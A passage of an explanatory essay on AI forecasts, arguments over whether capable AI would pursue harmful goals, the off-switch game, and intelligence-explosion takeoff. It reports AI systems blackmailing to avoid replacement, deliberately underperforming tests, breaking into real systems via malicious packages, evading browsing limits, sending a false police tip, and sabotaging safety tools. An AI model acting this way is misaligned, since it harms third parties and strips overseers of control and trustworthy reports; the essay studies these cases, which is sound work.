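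That score is respectable but not impressive. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 would happen, but not which ones, could have scored 0.21 by giving each a probability of 31%. Levermore also warned that accuracy over five years might be a poor guide to accuracy over forty. He already saw that text generation and programming had moved faster than the researchers expected, while robotics and game playing had moved more slowly.

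The table compares some of their forecasts with where things stood in November 2026. Each forecast is the year by which they gave the item a 50% chance.

| Item in the 2016 survey | Forecast | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Late: in 2023 researchers still put it in the future |
| Write simple algorithms in the programming language Python | 2024 | Met early |
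| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | Met early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | Met more than 20 years early |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and think of the theorems too | 2059 | Proving them: met more than 30 years early. Thinking of them: less clear |
| Do the job of an AI researcher better and more cheaply | 2096 to 2140, depending on where respondents had studied | Not met |

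The forecasts for mathematics were the least accurate. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems and scored 94% on FrontierMath, a set of problems with known answers, many of them harder than any in the Putnam competition.

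Later experts forecast progress in mathematics no better, though they had seen much more of deep learning. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve a long-standing open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. If the September result holds up, AI did it within two years of the survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Anyone who had expected the event in 2026 would have given a much higher number, though the forecast was not wrong, because 2040 has not come yet.

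The survey's forecast for AI researchers cannot yet be checked, but it is inconsistent with another of the survey's forecasts. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task better than people within 30 years, but they expected AI research, which is one of those tasks, to take 109. Those who had studied in North America gave 74 and 124 years. Different people answered the two questions. The researchers also expected machines to be able to replace surgeons within about 50 years, which suggests that they saw the difficulties of their own job more clearly than those of other jobs.

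Forecasting specialists have not done clearly better than AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 contest between experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). On 38 questions, resolved by mid-2025, about AI and other risks, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Todd looked only at AI in the 18 months before October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. Experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. He suggests that if those leaders said something would happen in six months, a good guess was six to 18 months.

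This is evidence against dismissing such statements as salesmanship, although the test covered only 18 months of unusually fast progress. Musk was also running technology companies when he forecast serious danger by 2024. Todd adds that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

### What experts expect now

The date for a 50% chance of HLMI barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, going from 2061 to 2060. In October 2023, after ChatGPT came out, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues gave 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. For the full automation of labour they gave 2116, compared with 2164 a year earlier. Yet they gave later dates than the 2016 respondents for 15 of the 18 milestones that both surveys covered. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier date for HLMI, unless they thought the last steps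 would go quickly.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), this time defining it in terms of office work. To qualify, a commercial system would have to outperform 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their useful tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The experts' median year, if it did happen, was 2050. The corresponding figures for superforecasters were 80% and 2047.

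Half of 80% is 40%, so these numbers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 50% chance only some years later. News stories could easily misreport this as experts expecting AGI by 2050.

The most-cited authors in Bostrom's 2013 survey also gave 2050. The typical expert's date had not moved closer in thirteen years of rapid progress, though the newer question sets a higher bar for the machine. The experts also answered it four months before the apparent solution of the Millennium problem, and one of their short-term forecasts had nearly been met before the survey closed. The institute had asked how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median answer was 3.4 hours, and the evaluation group METR measured a model at 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

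Some forecasters expect a much faster pace. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* when AI would be so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Between the start of the year and April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had since become slightly shorter.

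Researchers' views about the danger have changed less than their views about when human-level AI will arrive. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023, while that of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%. Researchers also took Russell's argument more seriously, with 54% calling the problem very important or one of the most important in the field, up from 39%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines that followed in January 2024, which said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headlines were closer to the truth than the Epoch Times had been in 2015, but they did not show how widely estimates varied. An extremely bad outcome was given at least a 10% chance by 38% of respondents and less than a 5% chance by 42%.

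Estimates of the risk also depend on who is asked and which outcomes are counted. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used a lower threshold, a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity over a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and at 10% if by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. Bostrom had kept his argument separate from any timetable, but these experts thought faster progress would raise the risk, mainly because governments and companies would have less time to adapt.

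### What would settle the remaining dispute

In 2016 people could still disagree about whether deep learning would ever do difficult intellectual work. That is no longer in doubt, and the forecasters who still disagree mostly do so about how much of the rest of human work will follow, and how soon. More test scores will not settle this. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* observes that someone can expect rapid gains on such tests and still believe that human-level AI is decades away, because they think the tests measure the wrong thing. Doubt about what the tests measure is a large part of the disagreement between Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has publicly argued for timelines of several decades, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster who expects AI to take over programming soon.

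The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI suggests a better test. Somebody could choose 50 non-physical occupations at random, give the same real assignments to AI systems and to professionals in the top tenth of each occupation, and have clients grade the results without knowing who did the work. The assignments would have to include the untidy parts of a job, such as finding out what a client wants and staying with a project for months. If AI passed in five of the occupations one year and 25 the next, a date as late as 2050 would be very hard to defend. If it stayed at five for several years while scores on other tests kept rising, Erdil would look right. Kokotajlo's forecast can be partly tested without a study, since it will look clearly too early if the leading AI companies still need their human programmers in the early 2030s.

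It would also be easy to test how reliable the surveys are. Researchers could answer both the question about every task and the question about every job, see that their dates were 70 years apart, and say which date they wanted to change. Until somebody does this, the surveys are better evidence of researchers' uncertainty than of when human-level AI will arrive.

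## Whether a capable machine would pursue harmful goals

Whether human-level AI will do harm is a separate question from when it will arrive. Etzioni, Pinker and LeCun argued that an intelligent machine would have no harmful goals unless someone gave it some.

### Why intelligence might be harmless

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, replied to Musk and Hawking in a December 2014 essay. He wrote that the popular fear of AI was wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy", in a passage reprinted in UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He saw no more reason to expect an AI program to start doing what it wants than to expect a calculator to start making its own calculations. In a later lecture, Etzioni called AlphaGo a savant that did not know it had won. He thought people expect intelligence and autonomy to go together because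 humans have both.

The distinction is correct, but companies have a reason to combine the two, since a program that can finish a job alone is worth more than one that waits for instructions. Muehlhauser of MIRI, writing for the World Economic Forum in the same month, assumed that human-level systems would make and carry out their own plans, whether to produce paperclips or to win an election. He was right that AI would become more autonomous. In security tests that Anthropic described in September 2026, its Claude models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

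Etzioni also knew that a program can do damage without purposes of its own. In 1994 he and Daniel Weld published a paper about this, which Muehlhauser mentioned in the comments on SeekingEternity's *Etzioni* (2014), a LessWrong post about the essay. In one of the paper's examples, a software agent told to free up disk space deletes files that nobody can replace.

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, argued that stories about AI takeovers project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In his view, humans are both clever and inclined to dominate each other because natural selection is competitive and produced both traits in the same species, but an engineer could build one without the other. Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, repeated Pinker's suggestion that AI might instead develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with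 no wish to dominate anyone.

The argument that machines are designed, and so need not share the drives that evolution gave humans, is a good reply to films about vengeful robots. It is weaker for deep learning systems, because engineers do not design a network's motives. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, so it is also a kind of selection. Networks do not compete for food or mates, so there is little reason to expect them to develop human ambition, but nobody has decided what goals they will develop instead.

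LeCun made a similar point in a 2015 Business Insider interview, *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*. He complained that films give machines caricatures of the worst human drives, such as greed and jealousy. He said real machines would not have these drives "unless we build these emotions into them", and he saw no reason why anybody would do that.

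Another objection is that a machine clever enough to take over the world should also be clever enough to understand its instructions. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker wrote that a robot would respond to "grab the waiter" by lifting the head waiter over its head only in a television comedy. He thought that intelligence includes working out what a speaker means and balancing one goal against another. By that standard, he called a machine that turned people into paperclips "artificially stupid", in a passage quoted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*. He added that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a machine and give it power.

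### Which premises are in dispute

These objections deny different parts of the case that Bostrom, Russell and MIRI had made.

| Premise of the case for concern | Who denied it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI systems will act on their own | Etzioni | Intelligence does not bring autonomy with it |
| A system may resist being switched off even though nobody gave it a survival instinct | LeCun in 2015 | Machines have such drives only if engineers build them in |
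| Competent people may give a powerful system a goal that leaves out something important | Pinker, and later LeCun | Nobody would be clever enough to build the system and foolish enough to do that |
| A system may understand what people want and do something else | Pinker | Understanding what people mean is part of intelligence |

Bostrom and Russell argue that an objective and sufficient competence are enough to make a machine dangerous, even if it has no malice or will of its own.

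Russell's example of instrumental convergence was a robot that fetches coffee, which it cannot do if it is switched off. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody will switch the robot off on the way to the kitchen. It then delivers the coffee 95% of the time, or 100% if it disables the switch first. If its only objective is to fetch coffee, disabling the switch is the better plan, even though the robot has no fear of being switched off.

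In 2017 Russell used this argument against LeCun in an interview with Vanity Fair. LeCun answered in an online exchange, reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He said he understood the idea but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people were "smart enough to design super-intelligent machines, yet ridiculously stupid" about the objectives they gave them. He also expected engineers to keep a way to change an objective that turned out badly.

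That is a much better argument than his remark about emotions. He accepts Russell's logic and makes a prediction about engineers, who do usually test their products and fix what goes wrong. But even people who aren't stupid can overlook something when they set the objective, as in Russell's argument about omitted variables, and they can amend it later only if the machine lets them.

Pinker's claim that the paperclip maker is stupid is harder to defend. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), he told Russell that what you want and how to get it are "two logically independent questions". If so, a machine's odd goal cannot show that it lacks intelligence, which is the point of the orthogonality thesis. This does not affect his prediction that nobody would give such a machine power.

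The reply to the argument about understanding is that a machine could know what somebody intends without caring about it. A con artist understands very well what the victim wants. People know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and they use contraception anyway. A machine could likewise predict that a plan would horrify its makers, and treat their reaction as an obstacle.

In 2020 nobody could properly test whether a machine that understood people would also do what they wanted, because machines did not understand enough. Pinker complained in the same conversation that if you asked a digital assistant for fast food restaurants other than McDonald's, it gave you a list of nearby McDonald's. Language models now handle such requests easily, so researchers can test this.

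### The off-switch model

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, turned the dispute about self-preservation into a small mathematical model. It cites LeCun's 2015 interview as an example of the view it tests.

In the model, a robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the person in charge, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer, telling the person what it plans to do and waiting for the person to let it continue or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is uncertain whether the action is good.

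Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. The person knows which value is correct.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the person | +10 | 0 | +6 |

Deferring is the robot's best option because the person stops the action only when it would do harm. The robot leaves its switch alone because it can learn from the person's decision whether the action would be harmful. If the switch went off at random, the robot would learn nothing from it, and deferring would never beat the better of the other two options.

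Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10. It gains nothing by deferring to someone who never makes a mistake, since acting at once also gives 10. If the person wrongly presses the switch one time in ten, deferring is worth only 9, so the robot expects to do better by disabling the switch. It would do the same if the action were really worth −20, because its choice depends on what it believes the action is worth.

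Most cases fall in between. If the person misjudges good and bad actions equally often, the robot in the table should defer as long as the person is wrong less than about 43% of the time. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good should defer only if the person is wrong less than about 2% of the time. A robot is sometimes right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

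Designers cannot simply make robots very unsure of themselves, because a robot that is too unsure is not much use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty reduces a robot's usefulness more steeply when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's irrationality. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot has to estimate what the person wants from what the person communicates. There too, the robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational, but if the person makes mistakes, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

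The model makes strong assumptions: there is only one decision, the robot's initial beliefs about the action are reasonable, and the person's choice is the robot's only source of information. The paper acknowledges that a robot that could find out more by itself might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide. The most important assumption is that the robot already wants what is best for the person. A robot that wanted only paperclips would not care what the person's decision revealed about the person's wishes, however uncertain it was about them.

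None of the robots in the model has a survival instinct, yet some of them disable their off switch, so LeCun was wrong to think that engineers would have to build that behaviour in. But the model also describes a machine that pursues a goal competently and still lets people turn it off, which supports his view that good design could prevent the problem. The model cannot show whether training a neural network produces that kind of machine.

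### What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Anthropic put its model Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company and gave it signs that it was about to be replaced. According to The Jerusalem Post, the model tried blackmail or similar misconduct in as many as 96% of the scenarios. In one run it read in company emails that it might be shut down, and threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair.

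Nobody had set out to give Claude a survival instinct. Gulf News reported in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* that Anthropic came to believe the behaviour originally came from internet text about evil AIs that want to preserve themselves. If that is right, the model was acting like a character in a story and, unlike Russell's coffee robot, had not necessarily worked out that it needed to survive to achieve something. Anthropic says its newer models no longer do this.

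Other tests fit Russell's explanation better. In *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, the safety organisation Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes did badly on a test on purpose, so that nobody would remove abilities it needed for a long-term goal. The goals in its standing instructions strongly affected how much it deceived people, especially when the instructions said that one goal was all that mattered. Apollo designed these tests to look for deception, so they show that the model could behave this way, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

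In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers during security exercises. Each model was asked to find a piece of secret data on a practice network and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public site from which most people install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords leaked by one of them to get into a real security company's database. Throughout, it kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model was more likely to admit that it might be doing harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

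Anthropic described this as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, and found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise. Russell had warned of something close to this in 2014. The incident also counts against the idea that understanding is enough, because the model could recognise the possible harm but gave it too little weight. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a LessWrong post about such incidents, draws the same distinction between being able to explain a consequence and letting it affect your actions.

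The case is limited as evidence because the exercise had asked the model to attack something and Anthropic had turned off safeguards that its public models have. The same is true of a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which Anthropic describes in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and in nine of 43 runs Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

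Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended action in more ordinary work. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that should have required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. Anthropic considered these much less serious than the break-ins and said the real-world effects were minimal. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing "I may have information regarding this case", although it had none.

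Most of these actions look like attempts to finish a task by getting around an obstacle. They support Russell's claim that a system can cause harm without wanting to, and they show that Etzioni's separation of intelligence from autonomy did not last once companies were selling agents. They are poor evidence for Bostrom's larger claim, because a model can cheat to get past a paywall without having lasting goals, let alone a willingness to seize power to achieve them.

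A few findings do suggest something more than impatience. Anthropic has collected case studies in which a model acted against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 experiment in which an experimental model learned to cheat on programming tasks and, as the bad behaviour spread, hid its intentions and sabotaged safety tools. Nobody had trained it to do either, whereas LeCun had assumed that engineers would know what they were building in.

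### Models that think about their own training

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), published by Apollo in October 2026, bears on whether models try to keep their goals. While reading records of routine tests on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, Højmark and Newman noticed that it occasionally considered how its actions might affect later versions of itself. For example, it might reason that if it did something bad now, training could reinforce the behavior and make it more likely to recur. Nobody had prompted it to think about this, and the tests did not mention training.

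OpenAI has reported the same kind of reasoning in one of its internal models, which sometimes generated requests for its developers to exclude an output from training or give it a low score.

GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but a model with bad goals would need the same skill to pretend to be good during training and keep those goals afterwards. Bostrom's treacherous turn requires a system that understands how its behaviour now affects what people do to it later. The finding shows that at least some models can reason this way without being asked, but not that any model has used the ability to protect a bad goal. Højmark and Newman's best guess was that the habit grew out of the model's efforts to work out what would earn it a reward.

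### Why METR thought the risk was low

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. It listed several ways it could be wrong, including that the models might be better at acting covertly, or might notice more often that they were being tested, than it believed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for the evaluation group METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards or to the training meant to give the models good goals, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected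 a higher risk.

Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, though Jurkovic and colleagues said that the company removed nothing and that they had not changed their conclusions.

METR thought existing models were safe because their abilities were still limited, and that reason will get weaker as the models improve. People sometimes mistake its verdict for support of Pinker and LeCun, who had expected advanced machines to be safe because of the goals they would have.

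### Experiments that could decide it

Cotra wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there were no settled methods for telling whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on a company's alignment tests, it is hard to know whether training has only taught it to pass them.

One experiment could separate imitation from reasoning about goals. Researchers could train two models in the same way, except that one model's training data would contain no text about AIs that protect themselves. They would then give both models long tasks and announce a shutdown, timed to come before the task was finished in half the runs and after it in the other half. If the model trained without such text still interfered with the shutdown, mainly when it would cut the task short, Russell would be right that a goal is enough to produce this behaviour.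 If only the other model interfered, and the timing made no difference, LeCun's position would look much stronger, because engineers could remove the behaviour by changing the training data.

Researchers could test the off-switch model similarly, by varying how confident an AI system is and how many mistakes its supervisor has made. A system that stops asking permission after the supervisor's first few errors resembles the robot that was 99% sure.

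It would also help to know whether models behave better or worse as they become more capable. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models about 30% of the time. That is an improvement, but the newer models did harm only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Nobody knows what they would have done if they had thought the surroundings were real.

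Any such test is less informative if the model recognises it. OpenAI found that after heavy training on difficult tasks, one model's reasoning had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested. This is a good reason to examine models during training, as Højmark and Newman recommend, because a finished model may already have learned what its examiners want to see.

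## How fast AI could improve itself

LeCun expected engineers to correct a machine whose objective turned out badly. To do that, they have to notice the fault, find its cause and test a repair while the machine is still too weak to stop them. They will get many chances if AI takes decades to go from human level to far beyond it, but they may get none if it takes a weekend. Sceptics who trusted ordinary engineering were relying on slow growth, while Bostrom's fear that one project could overpower the rest of the world depended on fast growth.

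Bostrom called this transition a takeoff. A slow one would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. As Brundage noted, Bostrom could not rule out a slow takeoff, but he thought people should take the other two seriously. Most researchers in the 2016 survey thought the transition was unlikely to happen within two years of human-level AI.

Fast change also makes it harder for governments to make good decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which the events of the past century happen ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks".

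### Good's argument and Bostrom's formula

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better one, does not specify how much better each machine would be or how long it would take to build. If each improvement is smaller or takes longer than the last, there may be no explosion.

Bostrom put the missing quantities into a formula in *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

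Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, weighted by skill. Recalcitrance is how hard further progress is. At first, human engineers supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom thought a system might reach a crossover point, after which most of the effort came from the system itself. From then on, as the system became more intelligent, it would also put more effort into improving itself.

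Suppose that effort is proportional to intelligence, and that intelligence starts at 1 and rises at first by 1 unit a year. Its growth after that depends on recalcitrance, which is how hard it is to raise intelligence further.

| Recalcitrance | Units gained per year at levels 1, 2 and 4 | Time taken by the first three doublings | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 1, 2, 4 | About 8 months each | Exponential |
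| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 1, 1, 1 | 1 year, 2 years, 4 years | Linear |
| Falls in inverse proportion to intelligence | 1, 4, 16 | 6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks | Without limit within a year |

Recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving the system. If it is constant, a system with twice the intelligence puts in twice the effort and improves twice as fast. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort, and the system improves at a constant rate. If it halves each time intelligence doubles, a system with twice the intelligence improves four times as fast, because it puts twice the effort into a problem half as hard. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into 12 months. A real machine would run short of chips, electricity or possible improvements before it became infinitely intelligent, and the formula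 would stop applying.

Recalcitrance could also rise faster than intelligence, in which case growth would keep slowing. The formula does not determine which of these cases is real, so people who agree with Good that machines could design better machines can still expect very different futures if they disagree about how recalcitrance changes.

### Walsh's six objections

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh (2016), who ran the 2017 survey, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. He doubted that it would then improve exponentially, and thought that people might have to do much of the programming "painfully" themselves.

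He first objected that whether growth is exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. A quantity that doubles every year, for example, rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. This is a problem for the table above, because there is no agreed unit of intelligence. But the choice of scale does not make a fast takeoff any safer for the people living through it.

Walsh objects that speed alone is not intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He also sees no reason to suppose that human intelligence, one point on a range that begins with cockroaches, is a special threshold at which an intelligence explosion could start. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) answers that a machine might think up to a million times faster than people and also form better mental representations than theirs. A simpler reply is that the threshold is the ability to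 do AI research, which a dog lacks however fast it thinks. A machine with that ability can join the people who are improving it.

Walsh also objected that being good at a task is different from being good at improving how one learns, and he considered this among his strongest objections. As of 2016, deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved deep learning itself, which people still had to improve by hand.

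His argument from diminishing returns has lasted better. If a system's first redesign adds 50% to its original intelligence, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, its intelligence will never exceed twice its original level, no matter how many redesigns it makes or how quickly it makes them.

The remaining objections were that intelligence may have natural limits, and that the work some problems require grows faster than computers improve. If every extra item in a puzzle doubles the work, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items in the same time. But Walsh admitted that the limits need not be close to human intelligence, and a machine does not have to solve such puzzles perfectly to outdo people at them.

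Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, had raised similar doubts a year before Walsh. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he weighed them against the case for an intelligence explosion. He accepted that an explosion might not happen but leaned towards thinking it would.

### Kelly on experiments and Chollet on environments

Kevin Kelly, one of the writers MIRI had answered in 2014, published *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* in Wired in April 2017. He argued that intelligence is not a single scale on which a machine could surpass people. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, and a pocket calculator does arithmetic better than anyone. He also objected to what he called thinkism, the belief that enough thought can solve any problem. Nobody can discover how a cell ages or how a particle behaves just by thinking, so even a superintelligence would have to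 wait for experiments.

Kelly is right that intelligence has no single scale, but an intelligence explosion needs only machines that keep getting better at the skills AI research requires. His point about experiments is stronger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which expects AI to bring about a century of technological progress in a decade, concedes that drug development and particle physics would speed up less than mathematics or computer science. AI research falls between these two groups. Its experiments run on computers, so nobody has to wait for cells to grow, but a large training run can occupy many thousands of chips for months.

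François Chollet, a Google engineer who had written a popular deep learning library, made a different case that November in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always specific to a particular body and environment. A human brain placed in an octopus on the sea floor, he wrote, would probably not survive for long. He also argued that most of what people can do comes from language, books, tools and other people, so a better brain in the same surroundings would not achieve much more.

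An obvious reply to Chollet is that an AI system would start with the internet, programming tools and thousands of copies of itself to work with. A language model is first trained on a large part of what people have written, which is the environment Chollet considered important.

Chollet also cited the history of science as evidence about recalcitrance. Science improves itself, since discoveries provide better instruments for making further discoveries. Yet by his account, progress has been roughly linear even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially, because each discovery is harder than the last.

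Even if this is right, progress need not be slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that human research effort grows about 4% a year, doubling every 18 years. If AI systems came to match the world's researchers and existing trends continued, AI research effort would grow about 25-fold a year, doubling every two and a half months. If each doubling of effort brings the same advance, progress would still be linear, but about 80 times as fast. This calculation assumes that the supply of chips keeps growing and that experiments keep pace, so Kelly's objection may matter more than Chollet's.

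### What AI systems can do

METR's November 2026 report on time horizons is the best-known evidence on how quickly AI systems are taking on longer work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers.

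In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time of the horizons never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A steady doubling isn't evidence for the exponential row of the table, although the two look alike. Most of the effort behind the doubling came from people and ever larger computers, whereas the table assumes that the effort comes from the AI system. Walsh's complaint about scales applies here too. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI systems than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

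The models METR tested also did worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgement. They designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This matters for self-improvement because a researcher has to choose which experiment is worth running, and no program can immediately check that choice.

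### AI systems doing AI research

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). Claude led a task if it did most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervised. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. Claude's share had been under 1% in February. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

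Claude was in effect grading itself, which is a weakness. Leading 26% of the work also does not make research 26% faster. If that part took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that are no faster than before limit the overall gain. Anthropic met this limit when Claude began writing code faster than people could review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

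METR tried to measure the effect on progress directly. Its staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index that combines many tests, gaining about 29 points a year, up from about 15. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

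This is much better evidence than a company's own survey, but it is still shaky. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR acknowledged that the 80% was a guess. It saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasons. The index also relies mainly on tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where training is easiest because a computer can check the result.

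Forecasters still took the report seriously. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all came to expect that, unless somebody deliberately slows down, by the end of 2027 a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Before the report, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%.

### The case for slower change

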